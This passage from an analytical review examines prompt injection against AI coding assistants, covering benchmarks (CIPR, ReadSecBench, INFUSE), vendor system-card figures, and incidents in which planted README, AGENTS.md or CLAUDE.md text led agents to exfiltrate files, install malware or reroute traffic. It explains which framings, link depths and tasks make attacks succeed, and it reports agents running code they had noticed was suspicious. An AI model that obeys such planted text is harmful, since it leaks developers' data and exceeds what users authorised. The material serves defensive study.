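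Sol scores 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, which suggests that the two companies used different sets of attacks or different settings. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra therefore can't be compared fairly, though the trends within each card are more reliable.

OpenAI also ran its own test, with GPT-Red as the attacker. Astra failed to resist 0.21% of planted instructions in outside content, down from 3.77%. But OpenAI had used the same automated approach to train Astra, so the model's training had already included similar attacks. For its fixed jailbreak test, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It doesn't mention a similar precaution for the prompt injection test, or say whether the attacker could change tactics after seeing Astra's replies.

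None of these figures is for coding alone, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, includes one that is. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the model in a constrained coding environment succeeded 0% of the time over 200 attempts, without any extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. Anthropic lists the coding test under robustness against adaptive attackers, who change their approach when one fails, so the result supports the view more strongly than a test with a fixed list of attacks would. But a real developer's machine probably gives an attacker more opportunities than a constrained test environment does.

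### Crude attacks and capable attackers

The main objection to the GitHub evidence is that the 43 attacks were not very good. Many posed as urgent system notices or invented a special maintenance mode, and all of them were in hidden comments, which are suspicious in themselves. Their writers probably had not refined them by automated search, a method some researchers have used to improve planted instructions.

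The search method may have made the sampled attacks cruder than those in the real population. A person reviewed a text only after two language models had flagged it as aimed at an AI, and both models could have missed a request that read like an ordinary engineering note. The stronger model had classed 11 of the 43 attacks as mere attempts to steer an assistant's writing, and only the manual review caught the mistake. Nakibly and Babo acknowledge that their review could not recover attacks the models had missed.

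Defenders of the view can reply that people actually made these attacks, so a developer deciding how much to worry should care more about them than about the cleverest attack a laboratory can produce. Nine of the 43 attackers also named the target assistant's own tools or output fields, so they must have read the project's configuration first. Four of the five models still obeyed none of them. The Opus 4.6 result also suggests that, at least in coding, persistence alone doesn't help an attacker much.

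That reply works for today's average risk, but it is weaker for someone a skilled attacker has singled out. Attacks from Gray Swan's much larger collection, which comes from people competing to break models, still succeeded against Astra in 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts. Small rates also matter when one planted file reaches many people. If 1,000 developers copied a poisoned rules file and each faced a 0.2% chance that the assistant would obey it, about two would be affected.

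The replay also included only attacks that arrived in issues or pull requests, which a model has good reason to treat as written by strangers. Nakibly and Babo did not search rules files or source code. A model that ignores a suspicious bug report may still accept the same request from a rules file, which it receives as the project's own guidance.

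## The view that the developer's task and settings decide

An assistant asked to run a project's tests has a reason to execute files that it might never run while fixing a bug. If such differences matter much, no assistant has a single compliance rate, and a figure like 84% or 0% describes only one kind of task under one set of settings.

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. Its benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), keeps the attack almost constant and varies what the developer controls: the task, the wording of the request and any extra instructions given to the assistant.

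### How CIPR works

Zhu and colleagues chose 20 popular GitHub projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. Every project had a build file (which tells the computer how to install the program), automated tests, and past bug reports and feature requests. They could therefore set the same four tasks in each: install and run the project, run its tests and make sure they pass, fix a reported bug, and add a requested feature.

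For the wording, the team collected 1,296 prompts from screenshots posted on social media and kept 635 after removing duplicates and unusable ones. A language model scored each prompt on 12 traits, such as vagueness and typos, and a clustering program sorted the prompts into 15 styles. After a trial run, the team kept the three styles that differed most from a neutral baseline. One was chatty and vague, one terse and incomplete, and one careless and full of typos. Another model rewrote each task in each style without changing what it asked for.

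The first of three settings had no extra instructions. The second added ordinary skills (packaged instructions for particular kinds of work) collected from GitHub. The third added security rules to those skills, such as a ban on running unverified code or a requirement to confirm before making network requests.

Every attack aimed to read a file listing the machine's user accounts and send it to the attacker. Zhu and colleagues planted code to do this in the build file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three tasks. In half the runs, the harmful code was in plain view in that file. In the other half, the file contained only a line that started a script in a deeper folder.

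An attack counted as successful only if a stand-in server received the data. This is stricter than the matching rule in *Your AI, My Shell*, which counted attempted commands. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify warnings in the record of each run. In 192 of these records, human labellers and GPT-4o both found 20 warnings, but the labellers found three that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o found three that the labellers did not.

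The four tasks, four styles (including the baseline) and three settings make 48 combinations. Each had 40 runs, one for each pairing of project and planting method, for a total of 1,920. All the runs used Codex with a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, and all but three produced usable results.

### How much the task mattered

The planted item in CIPR is code rather than an instruction, so its figures are attack success rates, not strictly compliance rates.

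| Task | Where the code was | Attack succeeded | Assistant warned the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and run the project | Build file | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the gap between the top and bottom rows as 4.5-fold, but 45.5% is 5.3 times 8.6%. Averaging their results for the 48 combinations gives the same two rates, so the 4.5 figure is the error. Without skills or rules, the gap was wider, at 44.7% against 4.4%.

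The paper gives 95% confidence intervals of 41.1–50.0% for running tests and 6.4–11.5% for fixing bugs. These are probably too narrow, because they treat every run as independent although each project appears in 96 runs. Zhu and colleagues also ran each combination of project and settings only once, so they can't tell how often the same attack would succeed if repeated. Neither problem is likely to explain the fivefold gap between the two tasks, and running tests had the highest rate in their smaller comparisons with other models and tools.

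The three tasks with planted test files give the strongest comparison. They share the same kind of file and the same attack, so the location of the code can't explain why running tests was so much riskier than fixing a bug. The comparison with installation is weaker because both the task and the planted file differed.

### Whether the assistant had read the planted code

Zhu and colleagues think the assistant interprets a file differently depending on its task, treating the build file as something to audit when it sets up a project and the test files as something to execute when it runs tests. They illustrate this with axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. During installation, Codex noticed a suspicious step that would run before the main installation and warned the developer. When asked to run the tests, it read a test set-up file that contained the planted code, gave no warning,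 and continued fixing failures and rerunning the tests.

The difference might instead have arisen because Codex opened the planted file more often in one task than in the other. So the team took the 641 runs without skills or rules and also calculated rates for only those in which Codex had read the file. The two tasks still differed. The attack succeeded in 51.3% of test runs and 26.4% of installations, and Codex warned the developer in 11.3% of test runs and 35.7% of installations.

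The paper does not give this breakdown for bug fixes and features, so the last row and the "not read" column below are calculated from its totals.

| Task | Read the planted file | Attack succeeded, file read | Attack succeeded, file not read | Warned, file read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 115 of 159 | 59 of 115 (51%) | 12 of 44 (27%) | 13 of 115 (11%) |
| Install and run the project | 140 of 162 | 37 of 140 (26%) | 11 of 22 (50%) | 50 of 140 (36%) |
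| Fix a bug or add a feature | 281 of 320 | 26 of 281 (9%) | 0 of 39 | 4 of 281 (1%) |

The last row changes what the low success rates for bug fixes and features mean. Codex read the planted file in 88% of those runs but warned the developer in only four, and it was less vigilant than during installation. The attacks mostly failed because fixing the issue didn't involve running the planted code. Zhu and colleagues similarly attribute the low rates to more selective inspection and editing in these tasks. The 8.6% is therefore not a sign that the assistant recognises attacks.

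The "not read" column also matters for the comparison with planted instructions, because an assistant can't be persuaded by a file it hasn't read. Installing a project runs its build file whether or not the assistant has looked inside, and in 23 of the 145 successful attacks, the data left the machine although the assistant had never read the planted file. During installation, attacks succeeded about half as often when Codex had read the file. That suggests reading it first helps, though only 22 installations went ahead without Codex reading it.

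### How much the wording mattered

The wording of the request had a much smaller effect than the task. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs with the neutral request, 21.1% with the chatty one, 20.5% with the terse one and 26.5% with the typo-filled one. After adjusting for the task and the extra instructions, Zhu and colleagues found that the terse request cut the odds of a successful attack by about 29% relative to the neutral one, with a 95% interval from 2% to 49%. The chatty and typo-filled requests did not differ reliably from the neutral one.

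Even the terse result rests on weak evidence. A test for any difference among the four styles gave p = 0.048, barely under the usual threshold of 0.05. The team had also picked these styles because they stood out in a trial on part of the same benchmark, and selecting them that way tends to exaggerate differences.

The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the terse result. It suggests in one place that an incomplete request makes Codex explore the project more thoroughly and come across the planted files, but argues elsewhere that a terse request makes Codex do less work, so it often stops before running the planted code. The second explanation fits the evidence better. In one issue from a keyboard firmware project, Codex made 52 tool calls, including 6 test commands, after the neutral request, and 37 tool calls, including 2 test commands, after the terse one. In the terse run, it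 never reached the tests containing the planted code. Terse requests also produced slightly fewer warnings overall (10.6% against 12.7%), which would be odd if Codex were discovering more of the planted files.

But that example comes from a kind of task where terse wording didn't help on average. Across the published combinations, terse wording lowered the attacks' average success rate from 28.7% to 13.3% for installation and from 51.3% to 41.7% for running tests, but raised it by one to two percentage points for bugs and features. Codex probably does less when the request is terse, but this seems to protect the developer mainly when the task consists of running commands. It is also a weak defence, because an assistant that stops early may leave the job unfinished.

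Research on general-purpose assistants seems at first to contradict the result for terse requests. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted users' requests by how much they left to outside content. Some specified the action and every detail, others specified the action but left details such as an amount to be looked up, and the most open asked the assistant to do whatever a document said. With GPT-4o-mini, a fixed attack and no defence, planted instructions succeeded in 87.5% of cases with the most open requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds.

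The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of vagueness. A terse request to run the tests still specifies the action, whereas "do everything on this list" lets whoever wrote the list choose it. "Make sure they pass", the wording of CIPR's test task, falls in between, because the assistant has to work out from the project what passing requires.

An attacker can exploit that gap by presenting the planted act as part of the job. *SecPO* (2026) describes a way of training models to resist planted instructions and reviews 140 attacks that still succeeded. Many presented the unauthorised act as a necessary step in the user's task, and in 75 of the 140 the assistant also completed that task.

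### Why security rules raised warnings more than safety

Adding security rules is probably the easiest change a developer can make. The fairest test of them is the comparison between the runs with skills alone and the runs with the same skills plus security rules. These rates are averages of the published combinations for each task:

| Task | Attack succeeded, skills only | Attack succeeded, security rules added | Warned, skills only | Warned, security rules added |
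|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 48.8% | 43.1% | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| Install and run the project | 26.3% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
| Add a feature | 16.9% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Fix a bug | 9.6% | 11.9% | 0% | 2.5% |
| All tasks | 25.5% | 22.3% | 10.1% | 14.8% |

In about 640 runs per setting, the rules brought 31 more warnings and 19 fewer successful attacks. The fall in successful attacks is small enough to be chance, but the rise in warnings is less likely to be. More than half of the extra warnings came during installation, where Codex already warned most often. During bug fixing, attacks succeeded more often with the rules than with no extra instructions (11.9% against 4.4%), but most of that rise had already appeared with ordinary skills, so the rules are unlikely to have caused it.

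Zhu and colleagues explain that the warning often comes while the planted code runs or afterwards, when the data has already gone. That is plausible, but they don't report how many runs had both a warning and a successful attack, which would show it.

The form of the attack may be another reason. A rule about network requests applies naturally to a command that the assistant writes itself. In CIPR, however, the assistant might run only the usual test command, and the planted code then makes the request from inside the test program. To apply the rule, the assistant would have to inspect the test files first and recognise what they do.

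The paper recommends stopping the assistant automatically whenever it raises an alert, but this won't save the data if the alert comes after the code has run. The paper's recommendation to check build and test files before running them deals with that problem better.

### Planted code and planted prose

CIPR is limited as a measure of obedience mainly because it plants working code. An assistant can trigger that code without following any instruction, just as a human developer would by running the poisoned tests. CIPR has no control in which a person or a simple script runs the same commands, which would show how much of the 45.5% comes from the assistant's behaviour and how much from running the tests.

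*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checked this view with planted instructions, testing 19 models on 40 tasks with 56 attacks hidden in places such as project files, settings and terminal output. Compliance rates varied across tasks about as much as in CIPR. They were between 7% and 15% on the ten bug-fixing tasks, but reached 47.9% on a task on setting up dependencies and 51.6% on a technical writing task.

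This supports the view that the task matters for planted prose too, but the kind of task doesn't predict the rate well. Another task on managing dependencies had a rate of only 8.8%, and the two tasks on writing or running unit tests had rates of 22.4% and 12.4%, far below CIPR's figure for running tests. Nguyen and colleagues didn't run every model or every attack on every task, and they describe these differences as associations, not as effects of the task.

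Their results for protective instructions differ greatly from CIPR's. They told the model to follow only the user's request and ignore instructions in files or terminal output, and repeated this after every command. Across five models, the mean compliance rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The size of the drop is uncertain because they had chosen tasks on which attacks often succeeded, and for some models the runs with and without the defence covered different sets of tasks. But a large drop makes sense for planted prose, which works only if the model follows it. Telling the model to ignore such instructions can prevent that, but it can't stop a test program from running the code the program contains.

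An assistant that took the same order literally would also ignore legitimate project guidance. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the effect on the user's own task ranged from a gain of 42.4 percentage points for one model to a loss of 16.9 for another.

Some evidence also goes against the view. *Your AI, My Shell* varied the developer's request in a small test, and compliance did not fall, perhaps because the planted text was in a rules file, which loads whatever the task. The task also can't make much difference to a model that almost never obeys. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack used by Ma and colleagues succeeded only 0.3% of the time without a defence. This suggests the developer's choices matter most for models that are already somewhat vulnerable.

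CIPR also ran all its tests in auto-run mode. Zhu and colleagues leave approval modes, which might matter most, to future work. An approval prompt might have stopped some attacks, but a developer who has just asked for the tests to be run would probably approve the command that runs them. The attacker's only goal in CIPR was to steal data, so the results can't show whether code that deletes files or stays hidden on the machine would look more or less suspicious to the assistant.

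## Whether plausible instructions succeed where openly malicious ones are refused

An attacker controls the wording of a planted instruction, though not the developer's task or settings. Security researchers commonly expect an assistant to refuse an instruction that looks like an attack and to obey the same instruction when it looks like routine engineering. Liu and colleagues removed hostile words from the requests in *Your AI, My Shell* because of that expectation, so their study could not test it.

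It is hard to test whether plausible instructions succeed where openly malicious ones are refused, because "plausible" covers at least three properties of a text: its stated purpose, its force, and its surroundings. Suppose an attacker wants an assistant to copy a private file to an outside server. The attacker may describe the copy as a backup, give no reason, or admit that it is theft. The attacker may order the copy or only recommend it, and may put the instruction alone in a short file or in the middle of several pages of ordinary coding advice. Each property can change without the others, so a polite suggestion can still be openly harmful.

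Testing which property matters requires changing one while keeping the act and the other two the same. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It varies the force of the request and the amount of text around it, but does not fully isolate either. There seems to be no comparable test of stated purpose for repository text. The claim that innocent wording succeeds where hostile wording fails rests mostly on incidents and demonstrations in which several things changed at once.

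### Orders and suggestions in ReadSecBench

Kao and colleagues built ReadSecBench, a benchmark of 500 READMEs, each from a different GitHub project with at least ten stars. The projects are split evenly between Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. One annotator planted an instruction in the set-up or requirements section of each README, and two others checked that it suited the project. The three mostly agreed on what was plausible (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Every instruction aimed to get a private file off the machine, and some also asked the assistant to delete the traces.

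The main tests used Anthropic's computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. The agent is a general assistant with access to the terminal, files and network, and its task was to install software by following the README. Kao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the private file reached an outside server, which they ran. For each condition, they averaged the results from three random samples of 200 READMEs, drawn from a set of 500.

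Researchers compared four phrasings of the planted instructions: a direct order, a suggestion, an appeal to the team's habits and an appeal to company policy. Direct orders succeeded most often, about 84% of the time according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*. Suggestions succeeded least often, and the appeals to team habits and company policy fell in between.

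The paper reports more refusals when the instructions were worded as suggestions. However, based on the agent's logs, it explains that the agent tended to skip steps that looked optional. This is different from refusing a suspicious step, since a person in a hurry to install something would also skip an optional step without suspecting an attack.

The direct order's success is some evidence against the idea that planted instructions succeed mainly because they give an innocent reason. In the paper's examples, the order gives no reason, while the suggestion mentions security and the policy version cites an employer's rule. But the versions differ in forcefulness as well as in the reasons they give, so the comparison can't show how much a reason helps when forcefulness stays the same. It shows only that the reasons in the softer versions did not make up for whatever those versions lost by being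 softer.

All four phrasings in ReadSecBench were designed to be plausible instructions. The benchmark includes no openly malicious ones, so the 84% can't be compared with a refusal rate for them.

### How much ordinary text surrounded the request

Kao and colleagues also varied how much of the README the planted text took up, from 5% to 90%. The published rates are all multiples of one-seventh, so each probably comes from seven runs.

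| Share of the README | File copied over the network | File uploaded to an online service | File sent by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 10% | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| 30% | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 90% | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

The paper concludes that the share of the file taken up by planted text makes little difference. The results are consistent with that but hardly establish it, because six successes in seven runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%. Network copies and uploads both succeeded most often when the planted text was only 5% of the file, as one would expect if the ordinary text helped hide it, but with so few runs this could also be luck.

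The position of the planted text within the README and the project's programming language also made little difference. Kao and colleagues tried three positions and found high rates at all of them. An assistant installing software presumably reads the whole set-up guide, so it would notice a late step too.

Moving the planted text out of the README had more effect. READMEs often link to other documents, and the agent followed those links on its own. Kao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the instruction was in a linked document than when it was in the README. Help Net Security gives a success rate of about 91% for instructions two links away, with the rate falling beyond that. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85%, which apparently excludes the linked versions.

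A more detailed test, again with seven runs per entry, shows the same rise and fall:

| Where the planted text was | File copied over the network | File uploaded to an online service | File sent by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the README | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| One link away | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Two links away | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Three links away | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
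| Four links away | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Five links away | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

Kao and colleagues think that one or two links make the agent less cautious and that longer chains make it more cautious. But attacks may also succeed less often on longer chains because an agent that has to open five documents in a row may give up before it reaches the last one, which would be counted as a failed attack. They recommend limiting agents to one level of links. However, planted text one link away worked at least as well as text in the README, so an attacker would lose very little under that limit.

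### The same theft by different routes

In that table, the results vary much more by how the file was sent than by distance. Across all six distances, the same private file left the machine in 34 of 42 runs by network copy, 31 of 42 by upload and 8 of 42 by email.

Kao and colleagues found that the agent refused far more often when the request involved email. They suggest that it had learned to treat messaging people as risky, but not copying files. Email also takes more steps, which could explain some of the failures but not the refusals.

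Comparing plausible and malicious wording is complicated because the kind of act requested can matter more than how it is described. If one planted instruction is to copy a file and another is to send an email, the difference in their success rates is weak evidence of the effect of wording.

Kao and colleagues repeated part of the work on four models in a simulated environment: Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model received 150 of the READMEs and a set of functions, some of which would leak data. The models called a leaking function in 46% to 79% of runs. A call counted even if no data left the machine, so these figures are not comparable with the 84%. They do show that models of that period from more than one vendor complied with plausible README instructions.

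### Whether the planted text looked innocent

The annotators judged the planted instructions plausible, but they knew the instructions were planted. Kao and colleagues therefore gave three READMEs each to 15 people who did not know this, mostly graduate students with technical backgrounds, and asked them to mark anything that needed clarifying, revising or removing. None of them identified a planted instruction as suspicious, and in 53.3% of the reviews the reader pointed out nothing unusual.

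Nobody had told the readers to look for attacks, which is realistic for a developer skimming a README. But the study did not include an openly malicious version, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught one.

Models did better when Kao and colleagues asked them directly whether a README was safe. GPT-4o flagged 90% of the files with planted instructions and none of the clean ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that carried out the attacks in the main tests, flagged 30%. When the instructions were in a linked document, GPT-4o flagged only 30% and Claude none. The scores are all multiples of 10%, so the test may have used only about ten files of each kind.

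The GPT-4o result can be compared with the simulation. If GPT-4o would flag 90% of such files when asked, and it obeyed in at least 46% of runs, then it would both flag and obey at least 36% of the files (0.90 + 0.46 − 1). This assumes that the two sets of files were alike, which is uncertain, but it seems likely that GPT-4o sometimes followed instructions it would have called unsafe if asked. If so, whether a text looks innocent to a model depends partly on what the model is doing when it reads it.

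### A long, mundane rules file

The best-known claim that ordinary-sounding instructions succeed where blunt ones fail comes from Forever Security, which sells software that monitors coding assistants for dangerous behaviour. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) dates the company's post to 22 October 2026. The software had stopped a customer's assistant from installing a malicious package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without asking the user.

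Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes the file as a 13-kilobyte document that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Codex reads a file of that size in full by default. When the company's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and then installed the package.

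Weizman and Samet say that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, but most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. They ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. Codex refused a short request to install a package, and Weizman and Samet credit the longer file's success to its length and mundane tone.

They may be right, but the long file and the short request differed in tone as well as length, and probably in apparent purpose. One line in a long set of guidelines looks like part of a company's normal set-up, while a lone request to install an unfamiliar package has no such context. A short request in the same mundane tone would have tested the effect of length. Help Net Security does not report how many times either version was tried, so the short request may have failed only once.

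A real attacker wrote this file, which is one advantage the case has over laboratory tests. Most of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub were crude, but this attacker was already writing planted text that looked like ordinary project guidance.

### Why 90% for Codex and 50% for Claude Code can't be compared

The attacker had aimed the file at Codex. Weizman and Samet wrote a separate CLAUDE.md file for Claude Code. It asked for a small settings change that sent the assistant's traffic through a server they controlled, presented as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code made the change about 50% of the time.

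Press reports differ on what the 50% figure measures. Help Net Security applies it to the settings change and says the researchers got code running within the same session in about a fifth of tests. Mynavi News describes it as the share of runs in which Claude Code processed remote code. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* says Claude Code completed the whole chain in about half of attempts. Help Net Security's account is the most detailed and gives a separate rate for each step, so the 50% probably refers to the settings change alone.

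The tests behind the 90% and 50% figures used different files with different goals and counted different outcomes, so the figures don't show that Codex is nearly twice as obedient as Claude Code. Coding assistants routinely install packages, whereas Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a settings change like the one tested.

The files were also selected differently. The Codex file was the attacker's own. Weizman and Samet found Claude much harder to fool, and the attack that worked on it looked nothing like the one for Codex, so they had probably tried other versions that failed. If so, the 50% is the success rate of their best version. The number of trials is also unknown, which makes the figure less certain. If 10 of 20 trials succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

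A fair comparison would give both assistants the same request and measure the same outcome. Even so, both rates show that a planted file written to look like normal company practice can succeed often against either product. It is unknown how often an openly malicious version of the Claude Code file would have worked.

### A suggestion that worked on four models

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack through a README that recommended a routine-looking check. The developer had asked the assistant to test the project's security, and the assistant treated the check as part of that job and ran the attacker's program. The attack worked on Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Both tools were in modes where a classifier approves commands it judges safe. According to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious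 Code Can Be Tricked* (2026), the researchers wrote the text for Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the other three models.

In an earlier incident, by contrast, the maintainer of a different project planted a blunt instruction for assistants to delete the project's tests and code, and Claude Code detected it and stopped. AI Now cites this as an example of a trivial attack that existing safeguards can handle.

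The pair is weak evidence about wording because one text suggested a check and the other ordered destruction, so they also differed in the act, the force and the apparent purpose. A request to delete a project's code would look alarming however politely it was worded. AI Now had also disguised the program itself, so the README's wording was only part of the deception. The team avoided overt instructions because it thought safeguards would probably flag them, which is a reasonable assumption but not a test result. The blunt instruction also did not fail completely, since AI Now says that assistants other than Claude Code did not stop it.

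AI Now's demonstration shows that the attack can work on four fairly recent models, but not how often, because AI Now gives no success rate. The demonstration is still a useful correction to the system-card figures for some of these models, since those figures come from fixed collections of attacks.

AI Now's demonstration seems to conflict with ReadSecBench, where suggestions succeeded less often than orders. The difference is probably that AI Now's recommended check looked like what the developer had asked for, while the step planted in ReadSecBench wasn't needed for the installation. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their attacks succeeded most often when the assistant's task already involved running the planted code. A suggestion may not need forceful wording if it appears to answer the user's request.

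Neither Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-5.5 identified prompt injection in the project when AI Now asked directly whether it contained any. In that respect, the text was better disguised than ReadSecBench's, most of which GPT-4o flagged. But better detection might not have kept the models from running the program. The Hacker News reports that in some runs the newer models detected a sign that the program was not what it was described as, and ran it anyway.

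### Whether the text sounds like the user

All of these accounts assume that the assistant judges a planted instruction by whether it seems reasonable. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that much depends on who the model thinks the instruction came from.

A model receives a single stream of text in which markers label each part with a role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues propose that models don't reliably follow these markers and also infer the role from how the text sounds, so a model can treat a command in a web page as the user's when it reads like something a user would write.

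To test this, they built probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in the markers for each of five roles, and trained a probe to tell from the internal activity which marker had been used. Because the passages were the same in every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. For each token t (a word or piece of a word) with internal state h_t, the probe gives the probability that the model represents it as the user's:

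Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

They then took user messages from 200 real conversations, relabelled them as tool output, and ran the probe on four models. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, when it should have fallen to about zero if the markers controlled the model's perception.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether an agent obeys a command more often when its Userness is higher. They wrote one command to send a private file to an outside server and 212 frames to put around it, some of which attributed the command to the user. They placed the framed command in web pages and asked an agent to summarise each page, making 1,000 attempts. When they grouped the attempts by the Userness of the command itself, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

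The command was the same every time, so what it does can't explain the difference. Frames that attributed the command to the user were 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Among those frames alone, higher Userness also went with more success, which makes it less likely that the probe was just detecting wording that attributes the command to the user. This is still a correlation, and a frame could change the model's behaviour in some other way and raise Userness as a side effect.

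### Absurd reasons that worked as well as sensible ones

Ye and colleagues also ran an experiment that is more directly relevant to stated purpose, in which they inserted text that imitated the model's own reasoning and argued for a harmful request. Plausible arguments succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 60% for absurd ones, such as a claim that the colour of the user's shirt made the request acceptable. When they rewrote the arguments to keep the meaning but remove the characteristic style of model reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%.

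In that setting, how the text sounded mattered far more than whether its reason made sense. This can't be assumed to hold for rules files and READMEs, because a model has little cause to examine text it mistakes for its own conclusion, whereas an instruction in a README still looks like someone else's. But the experiment suggests that when plausible text succeeds, the innocent reason it gives may not be why.

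Role confusion fits some of the evidence on coding assistants. In a reply quoted by Liu and colleagues, a model mistook a planted line for the developer's instructions, as role confusion would predict. Role confusion could also explain why crude attacks fail. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist mainly by recognising familiar attack patterns, so a blunt planted instruction would fail because it resembles examples from training, while an unfamiliar one would get through. They add that a model trained to distrust all uploads will also hesitate when the user wants a file uploaded.

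The account explains less about rules files. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, so a model that treats the text as the user's reads the marker correctly. The account also doesn't easily explain why the assistants in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* trusted an installation instruction in a README but not in an error message, since neither sounds much like a user.

Ye and colleagues ran the probes only on four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, which are smaller than the leading commercial ones, and only with agents that summarised web pages and did no programming. In an earlier test, plain planted commands without forged reasoning succeeded 26% of the time on GPT-oss-20b and 0% to 2% of the time on every other model. The 70% therefore describes a selected group of frames on a susceptible model and is not a typical compliance rate.

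But the experiment casts doubt on the simple claim that agents obey plausible instructions and refuse openly malicious ones. All 1,000 attempts used the same command, which told the agent to send a private file to an outside server. Although this is an openly risky act, the agent obeyed in most of the attempts where it represented the command's words as the user's.

### What a controlled comparison would need

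So only a small part of the contrast has been measured. In one study of an early-2025 model, direct orders succeeded more often than suggestions. Small tests have varied the amount of surrounding text, but they can't rule out either a large effect or none. Researchers studying relaxed validation have also compared rules files that recommend a practice with ones that insist on it. But the central claim, that assistants refuse a request when its harmful purpose shows and obey it when the purpose looks innocent, rests mainly on two anecdotes, Forever Security's short request and the blunt instruction that Claude Code stopped. The claim is probably true to some degree, since vendors train models on known attacks, but nobody has measured how large the difference is.

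A proper test would write instructions for each of several harmful acts in eight versions, covering every combination of an innocent or openly harmful stated purpose, an order or a suggestion, and a short or long file. The act, the position in the repository, the developer's task, the model and the tool would stay the same across versions. Comparing all the versions with an innocent purpose against all those with a harmful one would show the effect of purpose, and the same runs could be regrouped to show the effects of wording and file length.

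The number of runs needed is not large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between compliance rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each side needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 50% rate from a 30% rate takes about 90 runs per side. Twenty-three acts in eight versions each make 184 runs, or 92 on each side of every comparison. Testing whether two properties reinforce each other, for example whether an innocent purpose helps only when the file is long, would take several times as many runs.

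Testing many different acts once each would be better than testing a few acts many times. Voria and colleagues found that assistants tend to follow a given instruction either always or never, so 90 repeats of one planted request could provide little more information than a single trial.

The test would need control runs and a record, for each run, of whether the assistant opened the planted file and whether it refused, warned the developer or moved on without comment. The record matters for instructions phrased as suggestions, like those in ReadSecBench, because an assistant can skip an optional step without detecting an attack.

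The test also needs a model that still obeys planted instructions fairly often. On a model as resistant as Opus 5 appears to be, all eight versions would score close to zero, and the researchers would learn nothing from comparing them. If the model were open, they could also run Ye and colleagues' probes on it to see whether innocent wording works by making the act seem acceptable or by making the text seem to come from the user.

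## Instructions to relax validation and other security checks

When an assistant leaves out a safety check, the problem is less obvious than when it sends a private file to a stranger's server, because the code is usually only slightly shorter and still does what the developer asked. Programs need such checks because some of the data that reaches them is malformed, by accident or on purpose. Leaving them out is especially dangerous in C and C++, which let a program read or write past the end of a list in memory unless the programmer tests the position first. Without that test, an outsider may be able to crash the program or take control of it with a specially made file.

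Good programmers also leave out some checks deliberately. If one function has already confirmed that a number is in range, testing it again in every function that receives it takes time and clutters the code. Vendors give their own models similar advice. An unofficial prompt library reproduces Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, which it labels as official guidance for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt includes the line "Only validate at system boundaries", meaning the points where data arrives from users or outside services.

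Advice to skip validation is sound if another part of the program does the checking, but an attacker can plant almost the same advice in a project where it is dangerous because nothing else does. The assistant can only tell which case it is in by tracing where the data comes from. A filter that looks for hostile wording will miss the planted advice because it contains none.

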